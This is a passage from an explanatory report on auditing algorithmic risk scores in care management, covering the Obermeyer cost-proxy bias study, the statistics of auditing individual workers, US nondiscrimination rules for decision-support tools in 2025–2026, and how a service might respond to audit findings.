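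Auditors can also check decisions against facts that already existed but that staff could not see, as Grimon and Mills did in the Colorado trial. They looked at hospital records from the 180 days before each report. Among children with scores of 16 to 20, those whom teams investigated without seeing the score had suffered 0.24 standard deviations less earlier harm than those they did not investigate. This difference disappeared when teams could see the score. An investigation cannot change earlier harm, so selective labels do not affect this test.

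A care management service could check its staff's judgement using hospital letters that arrived after staff decided whom to keep. If staff are good at recognising risk, the people they kept should have had more of the hospital stays reported in those letters than the people they dropped. This check still measures risk rather than benefit, but it costs little and needs no lottery.

### Why one worker's figures are rarely enough

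These results are unreliable for individual workers with few cases, although managers will want them. Suppose 20 equally skilled workers split the 400 cases evenly, each dropping five people and keeping 15. The margin of error on one worker's gap in admission rates between the two groups would be about 42 percentage points either way. By luck alone, about five workers would have a higher admission rate among the people they dropped than among those they kept, and a manager who retrained them for it would be retraining people as skilled as their colleagues.

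An audit would need about 720 of one worker's cases in the same score band to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point gap. A care manager in the fictional county considers about 90 people a year, so collecting that many cases would take eight years even if they all had similar scores.

Figures for one care manager are more useful when they describe her decisions rather than her patients' outcomes. If most care managers drop a quarter of the people in a score band and one drops three-quarters, 50 cases each are enough to show that the difference is real. The difference isn't evidence that she is wrong, because her patients may differ from those of her colleagues. A blind review of 20 of her files would be a fair way to find out whether she is.

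Small patient groups raise the same difficulty, and an auditor who waits for large enough numbers may never examine them. Grimon and Mills calculated which effects remained plausible instead of relying only on a significance test. They first treated every change in a disparity, from a 200% reduction to a 200% increase, as equally likely, then updated those probabilities with the trial's data. In most cases this let them rule out an increase in disparities by ethnicity, sex or income, although none of the reductions was statistically significant. The result depends partly on the starting range, so an auditor should state that range.

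### An audit from outside

The best-known audit of a care management score is by Obermeyer and colleagues. Outside researchers usually see only a commercial algorithm's output, but this team also had the insurance claims that went into it and patients' later costs, diagnoses and test results. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital ran the programme mentioned earlier, which automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to their doctors.

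The algorithm was fair when judged by the outcome it predicted, which was each patient's costs for the next year. It did not use race, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

The researchers then compared the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia at the same scores. These differences arose because the model predicted cost. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, partly because they had less inpatient surgery and saw fewer specialists. A model that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate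 how ill Black patients were.

To test that explanation, the researchers trained new models on the same kind of data. Black patients made up 14.1% of those at or above the 97th percentile when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The model that predicted conditions was somewhat less able to find expensive patients, with the top group's share of all costs falling from 16.5% to 12.1%.

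The study also examined how far doctors had corrected the bias. The programme enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and the researchers simulated other ways to fill the same number of places.

| How patients were chosen | Share who were Black |
|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
| At random within each score level, at the actual enrolment rates | 18.3% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions within each score level | 26.9% |
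| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions overall | 29.2% |

The doctors' choices raised the Black share of patients selected by less than one percentage point compared with random choice at the same scores, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing the sickest patients at each score level would have raised it by almost nine points, so a much larger correction was possible without changing the algorithm.

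The doctors were not necessarily careless. Enrolment also depended on practical matters, such as which practice a patient attended, and the simulations could not include everything the doctors knew. A doctor who considers one patient at a time also cannot see that, across thousands of patients, Black patients are sicker than other patients with the same score. Someone has to analyse the cases together to find that pattern, which is a strong reason not to treat overrides as a substitute for an audit.

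The study covers one hospital, and its count of diagnosed conditions misses undiagnosed illness. If Black patients had less access to care, the count probably understates the gap. The researchers later worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on an experimental version that predicted health as well as cost, and it reduced the disparity by 84%. This result shows that the problem was fixable, but it doesn't show what the manufacturer's customers use today.

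### Duties to check for bias in late 2026

US law has changed considerably since the study appeared in 2019, and not always in the same direction. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* explains that these include tools that recommend care or determine eligibility, but not those for scheduling or staffing. A score that helps a clinic choose patients for care management is probably covered, but one used by a county social service without federal health funding would not be.

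The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) gives organisations a continuing duty to make "reasonable efforts" to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure protected characteristics, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools. Both requirements took effect on 1 May 2025. The rule does not specify how often organisations must check.

The focus on inputs is a weakness. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied excluded race, so a search for tools that use race would have missed it. The duty to identify tools does cover it because it used age and sex, but an organisation might then look only for bias by age and sex. The duty would not cover a tool whose only inputs were past costs, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

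*Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, gives examples of reasonable efforts to prevent discrimination. They include auditing how tools perform in real use, having staff override and report decisions that may be discriminatory, and reviewing past decisions by tools with known risks. The office, which handles enforcement, expects more of a large hospital than of a small practice.

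In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concerned gender identity. The other provisions, including the duties on decision tools, remain in force (Federal Register, 2026).

Another change may matter more for scores like the cost-based one. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. In July 2026 the federal health department, HHS, ended liability under its Title VI regulations for practices with unequal effects but no intent to discriminate. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the change applies only to Title VI, and that individuals already could not sue under Title VI over unintended effects.

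A cost-based score can underrate Black patients without anyone intending it. Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so federal action against unintended bias is now probably less likely, even though the duty to make reasonable efforts remains.

Clinics are also about to lose a source of information about the predictive tools in their software. Federal certification rules have required suppliers of certified health software to describe each tool's intended use, known risks, training data and external validation (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026). National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that a final rule published in October removes this requirement, along with the duty to manage the tools' risks, from 28 December 2026.

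One argument for ending the supplier's duty to describe the tool was that few clinical users engaged with the descriptions. That is believable, but busy nurses were never the most likely readers, and auditors need the information. The clinic still has a duty to look for bias, so it should require the same descriptions in its contract with the supplier.

Accreditors add some pressure to audit. The National Committee for Quality Assurance, which accredits US health plans, has asked plans to assess whether they sort members for services in a racially biased way. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance that includes checking AI tools for bias and monitoring them after adoption. Accreditors can ask to see a process for these checks, but an organization can have one on paper without finding much.

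### Who can audit?

| Auditor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | Has the records and can act on the result at once | May not want to find or publish a problem |
| A regulator | Can investigate and enforce the law | Looks only at what its law covers, often after a complaint |
| An ombudsman | Independent, and can examine how a whole system treats people | Can usually only recommend changes |
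| Researchers | Can test causes and publish their methods | Depend on others for data, and may take years |

The organisation has to do the routine auditing, because nobody else can check a call list every month, but it should not be the only auditor. An analyst who chose the predicted outcome will find it hard to see that it was a poor choice, and few programme managers want to report that their own threshold left programme places unfilled.

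A regulator can compel answers that researchers can only request. But a regulator that enforces discrimination law may not pursue a score that performs equally badly for everyone. Australia's Ombudsman could criticise the whole administration of the aged care algorithm, though he did not test whether its funding levels were clinically right.

Researchers can answer that kind of question if they get the data. The hospital records in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues were at least four years old when the results appeared. Weissman and colleagues worked at the health system that used the score they were testing, but could assess it only indirectly because the original formula was not public.

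Researchers are not always independent. The Colorado trial belongs to a research programme led by Rhema Vaithianathan, whose centre built the tool, and Emily Putnam-Hornstein. Registering the main outcomes in advance and using outside hospital records reduce that concern. Publication also helps others see mistakes. Grimon and Mills disclose that earlier versions of their paper reported a highly significant combined effect on disparities because a statistical command mishandled their data. A service that audits itself should have a second analyst repeat its calculations.

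### What should a finding lead to?

An audit is of little use unless someone has decided beforehand what counts as a bad result. The table lists suggested responses for the fictional county.

| Finding | Response | Who can make the change |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records are missing from the scores | Suspend the score and use last month's list | Lead nurse or programme manager |
| Admissions among people nobody phoned differ clearly from the predictions | Retrain or recalibrate the model | Analyst, with the board's approval |
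| One group is sicker than others at the same score | Change the predicted outcome | Programme board |
| The list is much longer or shorter than staff can handle | Set a new threshold | Service director |
| A team's removals look no better than chance, and blind reviewers disagree with most of them | Require second sign-off for that team's removals, for six months | Programme board |
| Blind reviewers support most additions, and referral places keep running out | Add referral places | Service director |
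| Staff leave obvious errors on the list | Reduce caseloads or change targets before retraining staff | Programme manager |

A service should not wait for statistical proof before suspending a score. If a data feed has failed, the service already knows that the scores are wrong, and each day of delay affects more people. Retraining can usually wait for better evidence. If 1,000 people below the threshold have an average predicted risk of 10%, the predicted number of admissions is 100, and the actual number will usually fall between about 81 and 119 if the predictions are accurate. A count of 140 would therefore be a reason to replace the model, but a count of 108 would not.

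The response to an audit finding has to fit the cause. If a bias comes from predicting cost, retraining the model on newer data will not remove it. Lowering the threshold for everyone would bring in more of the Black patients whose needs such a model underestimates, but also many healthier people who would take up the extra places. Changing staff's decision rights would not do much either, since doctors in one such programme already had the right to choose and barely altered the result.

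Retraining a model can undo a programme's success. Suppose outreach cuts a group's risk of admission from 30% to 22%. A new model trained on those results will estimate the group's risk at 22%, below the 30% threshold for outreach. The service then stops phoning these people, and their risk returns to 30%. The analyst can avoid this by training the model on people who weren't phoned, so that it predicts risk without outreach. But those people differ from the ones staff chose to phone, so the estimates will be much more reliable if the service decides at random whether to phone some of the people near the threshold.
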